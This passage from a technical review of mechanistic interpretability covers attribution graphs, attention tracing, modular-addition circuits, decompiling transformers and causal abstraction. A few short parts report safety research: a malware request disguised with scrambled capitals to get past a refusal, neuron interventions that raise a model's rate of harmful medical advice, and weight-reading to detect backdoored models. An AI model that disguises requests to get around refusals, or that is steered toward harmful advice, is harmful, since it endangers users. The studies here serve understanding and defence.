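Making the same changes in the 18-layer model and its local replacement produced similar responses in the activations one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are most reliable for effects that span few layers.

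Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even for those prompts the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

Sometimes the error nodes contain the important step. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters and capitals, and Claude refused it. They could not trace the source of the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. In a more typical example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest came from error nodes.

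Graphs also leave out inactive features. The five-edge graph above contains nothing from the first pair because h₁ and h₂ are both 0, even though the answer depends on both being 0. Claude uses a similar mechanism for questions it can answer: features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find this mechanism.

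Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could compute the same activations differently from the original network, and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. Its features may also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single "say during" feature was active on all of them.

There is some evidence that graphs are useful in practice despite these problems. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to the image generator FLUX.1 and asked annotators to judge the results without knowing which images came from an intervention. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from a graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing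 features chosen because they were active together.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph explains one output. Researchers from five organisations describe these graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms in a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. For example, the Dallas graph shows how a model gets from one city to one capital, but not directly how it stores facts about capitals in general.

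*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that tracing a single prompt can be misleading. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. The feature with the largest effect on "18" raised the logits of years after 12 and lowered those of earlier years, as a "greater than" feature should. But when the researchers changed the starting year, the feature still raised and lowered the logits of mostly the same years. It promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. The feature therefore helps with this prompt without comparing the ending year to the starting year.

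To describe connections that hold for every prompt, Ameisen and colleagues calculate weights directly from the transcoder. The weight from feature s to a later feature t is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of the vectors that s adds at the layers in between:

V(s, t) = (Σ dₛₗ) · eₜ

These weights show, for example, that "harmful request" features receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. A list of such inputs is closer to a general rule than any single graph is.

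Most of these weights are hard to interpret because of interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. In a sample of 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant proportion of even the largest one-millionth of weights. To filter out such pairs, they multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

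adjusted weight = V(s, t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over many tokens. The adjusted connections of a "say a game name" feature made much more sense than the raw ones.

But the adjustment also removes real connections in which one feature suppresses another. In the equality network, h₁ has a weight of −1 on g₂. On inputs of 0s and 1s, g₂ is active only when the first pair is equal, which makes h₁ 0. The two units are therefore never active together, and the adjusted weight is 0. Yet when h₁ is active and the second pair is also unequal, this connection keeps g₂ at 0, which is part of how the network produces "same". The weights also cover only direct connections through the residual stream, not those that pass through attention heads.

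### Explaining attention

Fixing the attention weights makes the graphs easy to calculate, but it leaves out the reasons a head attended where it did. For some prompts, those reasons are the whole explanation. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to it.

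Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by breaking up the attention score, which is the number that a head assigns to a pair of positions before the softmax. If q is the residual stream at the current position and k is the residual stream at an earlier one, the score is qᵀWk for a fixed matrix W. Writing each stream as a sum of feature vectors turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

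score = Σ aᵢaⱼ (vᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. For the second "Aunt", the heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" within these heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended more strongly when the object and colour matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that control these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the algorithm one might expect, in which the model works out the colour of bananas and compares it with the stated colour.

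These graphs use SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so effects through MLP layers are not linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. A high attention score also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to a position, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the others.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University went further and replaced the attention layers too, using a separate set of sparse features. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, its website can now generate such graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that contribute to each attention score.

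### Neurons reconsidered and automatic descriptions

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train and are never exact, so it matters whether neurons could be used instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage because many used the output of the MLP layer, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. When the researchers scored neurons with relevance patching, about 200 in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results on subject-verb agreement, similar to the number of SAE features needed.

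They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of this model. From 257 influential neurons, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into six groups much like those in Claude. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer.

Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but they set weakly active neurons to 0 in that comparison. The newer result shows that a task can depend on few neurons, but not that each neuron has one meaning. The circuits are also still too large for a person to interpret easily.

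The same team automated the grouping and labelling in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). ADAG first records how much each input token contributed to the activation of each neuron in a graph, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model proposes descriptions of each group, and another predicts the group's scores from each description. ADAG keeps the descriptions that give the most accurate predictions.

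On the groups that people had chosen for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 and 0.65). A language model made the predictions in both cases, so the scores do not directly measure how useful the descriptions are to people.

When ADAG formed its own groups, switching off one that it linked to capital cities changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Switching off a "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone. The researchers still had to choose how many groups to use.

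ADAG was also used to investigate a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills. Without intervention, 28% of the replies were harmful. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that responds to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%, although both changes also made more replies incoherent. Across about 150 rewordings of the prompt, harmful replies were more common when the first group contributed less (correlation −0.70) and when the second contributed more (0.71).

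## Recovering the algorithm from the weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but a rule recovered from the weights should also hold for inputs that nobody has traced. Researchers have recovered such rules most fully for small networks that perform a single, well-defined task.

### Addition on a circle

The classic example is modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. After the highest number, counting starts again at 0, so 3 + 6 = 2 when the modulus is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers with modulus 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but kept failing on the others. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed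 improvement grokking.

The trained network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P and P is the modulus. The frequency is how many times the numbers go around the circle before they start again at 0. The network adds a and b in three steps.

First, the embedding looks up the cosine and sine for a and for b. Second, the attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle:

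cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Third, the output weights turn these two values into a score for every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, because a + b − c is then 0 or a multiple of the modulus, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

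With modulus 7 and frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 6 is at 308.6°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The table gives the scores for 3 + 6 at each of the three distinct frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
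| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. The closest wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores widens the gap to 1.60 with the first two frequencies and 3.5 with all three. The extra frequencies matter even more with modulus 113, where the closest wrong answers score 0.998 on a single frequency, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

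Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were sizeable in the embedding, and later layers used five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the neurons' activations closely followed the cosine and sine of the total angle. A weighted sum of five cosines, as in the third step, explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

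They then intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the part of the logits that the algorithm leaves out seems to be mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

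The algorithm also explained the delayed improvement. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circle method during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy then rose suddenly as training removed the memorised answers.

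The analysis took a lot of manual work and depended on describing the weights in terms of waves. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this appearance came from the choice of coordinates. With modulus 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. In coordinates based on the exponents, the network uses few frequencies and again works by addition on a circle.

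### Clock and pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the "clock" and describes another, the "pizza", that gives the same answers. The pizza procedure averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

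The clock procedure has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. The pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The equality network computes |x₁ − x₂| in the same way.

The two procedures give different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance from the midpoint to the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, and it is hard to tell which line it is on. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the pairs that add up to 2 give these scores:

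| Pair | Clock: score for 2 | Clock: nearest rivals | Pizza: score for 2 | Pizza: nearest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both procedures choose 2 every time, but the pizza procedure does so by a small margin for the pair 3 and 6. A second circle, with frequency 2, can make up for this because it gives the same pair a score of 0.90.

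Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell apart two networks trained to add modulo 59. One network had ordinary attention, and the other had attention weights fixed at a constant. In the network with fixed attention, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on a − b. When they kept only one circle in its embedding, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

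Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched sharply from showing signs of the pizza procedure to showing signs of the clock. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers in other ways, such as along a line, and the researchers left the analysis of those networks' algorithms for future work.

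In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the two kinds of network use different algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published models and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both kinds of network, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc that results from adding two points on a circle, as in the pizza procedure. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. They report that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already found a single divide-and-conquer method in both transformers and plain layered networks.

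Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on logits and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied on the signals entering the first layer of neurons. Networks can represent their inputs the same way at that stage and still use them differently afterwards. The newer result therefore undermines the claim that attention adds the angles, but doesn't account for the difference in the logits.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

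Nanda and colleagues had to recognise the algorithm themselves. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, automated much of this work for small transformers. RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Their version of it starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself, and has four main operations:

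- **select** calculates how strongly each position should attend to each earlier one.
- **aggregate** uses those scores to take a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far.
- **element_wise_op** applies a function separately at each position, as an MLP layer does.
- **project** turns a variable into logits.

The first stage rewrites the transformer exactly. The residual stream is a sum, so the program can give each path through the network its own variable. In the first layer, the stream is the token embedding plus a position embedding, and a head's attention score splits into four parts: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. If E is the embedding matrix and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, the part for pairs of tokens is the table

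EᵀQᵀKE

Each row and column of this table stands for a token, so a person can read it directly, unlike the original matrices. The translation is exact only if a fixed linear step can replace normalisation.

The exact program is usually far too long to read because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A transformer with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, but one with four layers of four heads each becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

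The second stage shortens the program by intervention. An optimiser looks for inputs to each line that it can replace with constants while changing the model's output as little as possible, and deletes lines that no longer affect anything. The optimiser works in steps to avoid writing out the full program. The software then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with primitives, simple operations from a prepared list, such as matching identical tokens or selecting the previous position. If no primitive fits, a person can inspect the matrix or function directly.

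Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program and the model agree on at least 90% of test inputs. To agree on an input, they must make the same prediction at every position that counted in training.

For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, pruning cut the 16,201,616 lines to three:

1. Average the token vectors over all positions so far.
2. Turn the average into logits.
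3. Apply softmax to get the prediction.

In the string "a b a c a", the average is 0.6 for "a" and 0.2 each for "b" and "c", if we ignore the special markers around the string. The largest average gives the largest logit, so the program outputs "a". The one-layer transformer reduced to an equivalent three-line program.

Copying takes a few more lines. Suppose a model reads "C A T" and a separator, and must then write "C A T" again. The program's first two lines store the preceding token at each position. The next two find the position whose stored token equals the current token and fetch the token there. Once the model has written "C", the program finds the position after the first "C" and fetches "A". The remaining lines turn this token into logits and favour an end marker if no other token scores highly. The primitives treat the separator specially so that copying begins with the first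 token.

This is the rule that continues A B A B A with B, and the software recovered it without anyone specifying it in advance. The program works only if every token in the string is different, because a second "C" would give it two positions to fetch from. Huang and colleagues found two programs, in different models, for strings in which only the pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique.

Some programs are readable even though no primitive fits every step. In a program for sorting numbers, a table directs attention to the smallest number that is larger than the current one, and a function then picks out the strongest candidate. Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens so far and allows another opening bracket only if

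(opening brackets − closing brackets) < 4 × start markers

An average contains only shares, not counts. The start marker occurs exactly once, so the program can test the depth by comparing the brackets' shares with the marker's share.

### Which models decompile

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least some models generalised to the longer inputs on eight of eleven algorithmic tasks. Decompilation succeeded for these models and failed for those that did not generalise. The researchers also tested models on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Models generalised on 14 of these, and decompilation succeeded on nine of the 14 and on none of the other three.

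This supports an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues attribute the failed decompilations to the models, which may rely on tangled shortcuts that no short program describes. But part of the pattern may come from the test, which requires a program to match the model on inputs up to three times as long as those in training, including any mistakes the model makes there. When they required a match only at training lengths, they could decompile some of the models that did not generalise, but not others.

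Decompilation can also fail for technical reasons. It worked on the models for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed on the model for brackets nested up to 3 deep, because a linear step could not replace normalisation in that model.

The 90% criterion compares only predictions, but the program comes from the model's own weights, which makes the evidence stronger than a match between outputs. For example, the rule "count the 1s" matches the equality network's answers on all sixteen inputs, but pruning that network could never produce that rule. A further check would be to change a variable in both the program and the model and see whether their results still agree.

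According to Huang and colleagues, a program treats tokens and positions as variables, so it covers inputs that a circuit does not. A circuit is usually specific to one sentence template and one input length. For the copying task, a circuit would need connections from every position to the final prediction, because the relevant pair of tokens could be anywhere. The program replaces these connections with a single search for a matching token, which works at any length the model accepts. It also specifies the operation each remaining part performs, whereas a circuit only identifies which parts matter.

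### A transformer designed for extraction

A different approach is to design the network so that its algorithm is easy to extract. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each module adds a number to the list instead of changing the old ones. Attention heads only copy numbers between positions. Small MLPs do the arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time.

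At the start of training, each input to a module can be a blend of several numbers, but training gradually narrows it to one. Software then checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, it searches for a formula that fits the inputs and outputs. It then assembles the results into a Python program.

On the task of deciding whether the current and previous bits differ, the extracted program simplifies to

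y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

where x₁ is the current bit and x₂ the previous one. This is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they are not, so it is another formula for the comparison that the equality network makes within each pair.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. An earlier method for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, was fully accurate on 21. The new method also produced close approximations on five tasks with continuous values, which the earlier method could not handle. The new method's lowest accuracy was 2%, on a task about motion in a magnetic field.

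Zhang and colleagues could also change which algorithm the network learned. To find the larger of two consecutive numbers, the network normally learned the formula x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When the researchers removed the MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead. As with the clock and the pizza, the network's design influenced which correct algorithm it learned. An extracted program therefore describes the Discrete Transformer it came from, and an ordinary transformer might solve the same task differently.

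### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Running the network on every possible input always provides such a proof, but someone who understands the network can use a shorter one that skips most of the cases.

For example, running the equality network on all sixteen inputs proves that it is always right. But someone who knows that its answer depends only on whether each pair matches can prove the same thing by checking four cases.

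Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. On the input 3, 10, 9, 2, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on the 10.

They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which rely on this explanation to different degrees. The table compares three of them.

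| Proof | Main shortcut | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also groups together numbers well below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound on accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its bound is much lower. The models are equally accurate in every row. The bound falls because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

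A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof with a high bound. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Proofs of the same length tended to give higher bounds for models whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, as the explanation assumes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability work, describes compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Compact proofs also guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs, while the 90% criterion for decompiled programs relies on a sample.

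But worst-case reasoning can be too strict. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores, the errors were small. To prove a bound, they had to allow for the errors adding up in the most harmful way, which made the bound useless. The actual combined error was orders of magnitude smaller than this worst case, but they had no short explanation of why. This problem is likely to get worse in networks with more layers.

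### How far this reaches large models

All of these methods start from a network with one clearly defined task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a short program, because its training data cover so many subjects and skills. But a language model may contain short programs for particular tasks. The copying rule is the best candidate, since researchers have found attention heads that carry it out in real language models. Some models also add numbers in a clock-like way.

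The program's size is another obstacle. By Huang and colleagues' formula, the exact program for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would have more than 46 trillion variables before pruning. Their method avoids writing out the full program, but they have not tried it on a language model. The method also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most current models no longer use.

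Large language models can now do some of the work of recovering algorithms from weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. They then gave the weights to Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each to translate them into Python without running the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In both programs, two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

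This network was unusually easy to read because it began as a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and its units behave like on/off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out from the weights where objects were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what.

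They also asked Astra to pick out small language models that someone had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Reading only the weights, Astra identified the altered model in ten out of ten runs when the tampering happened during the original training, and in seven out of ten when it happened afterwards. Astra never found the trigger or described what the model would do.

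## Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

Researchers can test whether a network works the way a program does, and not just whether their predictions match, by changing a value partway through the program, making the matching change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agree. The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, treats the algorithm as a causal model, like the gas grill in the first section, so researchers can intervene on it as they do on the network.

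*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y to get a sum S, and then adds z. To test this, researchers pick a part of the network that might hold S. They run both the algorithm and the network on one input, called the base, but replace the values of S and the chosen part with those they take on a second input, called the source. This replacement is an interchange intervention. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, that is good evidence that the chosen part holds S, since the base alone gives 6 and the source alone gives 15.

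On the network's side, this is ordinary activation patching. The difference is that the algorithm predicts the exact result of each patch in advance.

Researchers also look for values like S with probes, small models trained to read a value from a network's activations. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues show with a small network built for the purpose. An interchange intervention on unused information would leave the output unchanged, so that information would fail the test.

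### The consistency condition

Let L be the network and H the algorithm (for "low-level" and "high-level"). In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard, the two must satisfy

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i on the network. Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all its variables. The alignment map τ translates those values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention itself. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

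For the equality network, the algorithm is the circuit of three comparisons from the first section. The alignment map is:

| Variable in the algorithm | Part of the network | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| the four inputs | x₁ to x₄ | unchanged |
| B₁ (first pair matches) | h₁ and h₂ | 1 if both are 0, and 0 if one of them is 1 |
| B₂ (second pair matches) | h₃ and h₄ | 1 if both are 0, and 0 if one of them is 1 |
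| C (the answer is "same") | y | 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is above 0 |

This map simplifies the network by leaving out the second hidden layer, merging pairs of units into single variables, and merging values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as "unequal". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every abstraction that groups a network's variables in this way is a combination of these three steps. The map has no entry for states that no input produces, such as h₁ and h₂ both at 1.

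We take the base input (1, 1, 0, 0) and the source (1, 0, 0, 0), and swap in the source's values for the first pair.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | B₁, B₂ | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | same |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 | different |
| Base with h₁, h₂ and B₁ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 | different |

The network and the algorithm both switch from "same" to "different". A harder case uses the base (1, 1, 0, 1) with the same source. The answer for both inputs is "different", but the swap makes both pairs unequal, so the algorithm predicts "same". The network's second hidden layer then receives d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 1, so y is 0 and the answer is "same", as predicted.

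Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The equality network has 512 possible interventions that swap one pair's units and 4,096 that swap both pairs' units from separate sources. The outputs match after every one, so the accuracy is 1. They match because h₁ and h₂ are always copied together from a real run, so the later layers compute what they would if the source's first pair had been in the input.

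If the base and the source are the same input, the measure only tests whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that a network can do a task perfectly and still score badly when the source differs from the base.

The test rules out one of the rival rules from the first section, which compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. Every hidden unit is 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so patching any group of hidden units has the same effect whichever of these inputs is the source. But x₁ equals x₃ only in the first input, so the rival rule predicts opposite answers for the two patches, and one prediction must be wrong.

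### Variables spread across neurons

In a trained network, the variables of an algorithm seldom correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a two-unit network for the function "x₁ and x₂":

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm stores each input and then combines them. We can test whether h₁ stores x₁ by running the network on the base input (0, 1) but replacing h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1). The same replacement in the algorithm gives it two 1s, so it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ from the source is 0.60 and h₂ from the base is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the output is "false".

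The test fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. The weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, and rotating the hidden layer back separates them again:

r₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

r₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If we swap r₁ instead of h₁ and then undo the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The two tests used the same network and differed only in the choice of coordinates.

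For a layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, learns it. Let R be a rotation matrix, and let m be a list with a 1 for each rotated coordinate that is supposed to hold the variable and a 0 for the others. An intervention replaces the base activations with

R⁻¹[m × (R h source) + (1 − m) × (R h base)]

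The method keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Researchers still choose the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) studies the language model Alpaca with a version of the method that also learns the number of coordinates.

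### The hierarchical equality experiments

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on the equality network's task, which they call hierarchical equality. This time they trained the network, which had three hidden layers, and each object was a random vector instead of a 0 or a 1. The network made no mistakes, even on vectors absent from its training data.

The three algorithms tested always give the right answer. One makes both comparisons between objects as separate steps, one makes only the first comparison as a separate step, and one stores the first object and makes both comparisons at the end. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in the first hidden layer. Since there are only two answers, guessing scores about 0.5.

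| Algorithm | Best learned rotation | Best group of neurons found by search | Group of neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| First object stored | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

None of the groups of neurons tested came close to matching the algorithm with both comparisons, but a rotated space matched it perfectly. The search covered only windows of neighbouring neurons and missed better groups, as the 0.73 result shows. The rotation scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that trained the rotation. However, the third algorithm was scored the same way and stayed near 0.5.

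A perfect score might also occur if the coordinates store both objects in a pair and the network compares them later. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by training a second rotation to isolate the first object within the coordinates for the first comparison. The rotation scored 0.51, so these coordinates seem to hold the result of the comparison rather than the objects.

The same check had a different result for the language model BERT. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second reached an accuracy of 1.00 in layer 9. But the coordinates for the second variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of up to 0.98. The model seemed to be storing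 the two words there rather than the relation between them. An algorithm can therefore get a perfect score even if one of its variables misdescribes what the network has computed at that point.

They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which gave the right answer half the time. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. This was an early sign that the test can be too easy to pass.

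### Abstraction under translation

A rotation redescribes a network without losing information. Geiger, Harding and Icard call any such reversible redescription a translation. They define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations one permits.

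For example, a circuit for the equality task can have two inner variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether x₁ equals x₂. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. No variable compares x₃ with x₄, but D₁ equals D₂ exactly when x₃ equals x₄. A translation can therefore replace D₂ with B₂, defined as "D₁ equals D₂", which gives the circuit with three comparisons.

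The drawback is that simple interventions on the algorithm become strange ones on the circuit. Setting B₁ to 1 requires fixing D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ to compare x₃ with x₄. Geiger, Harding and Icard use this case to ask whether such a circuit really implements the algorithm.

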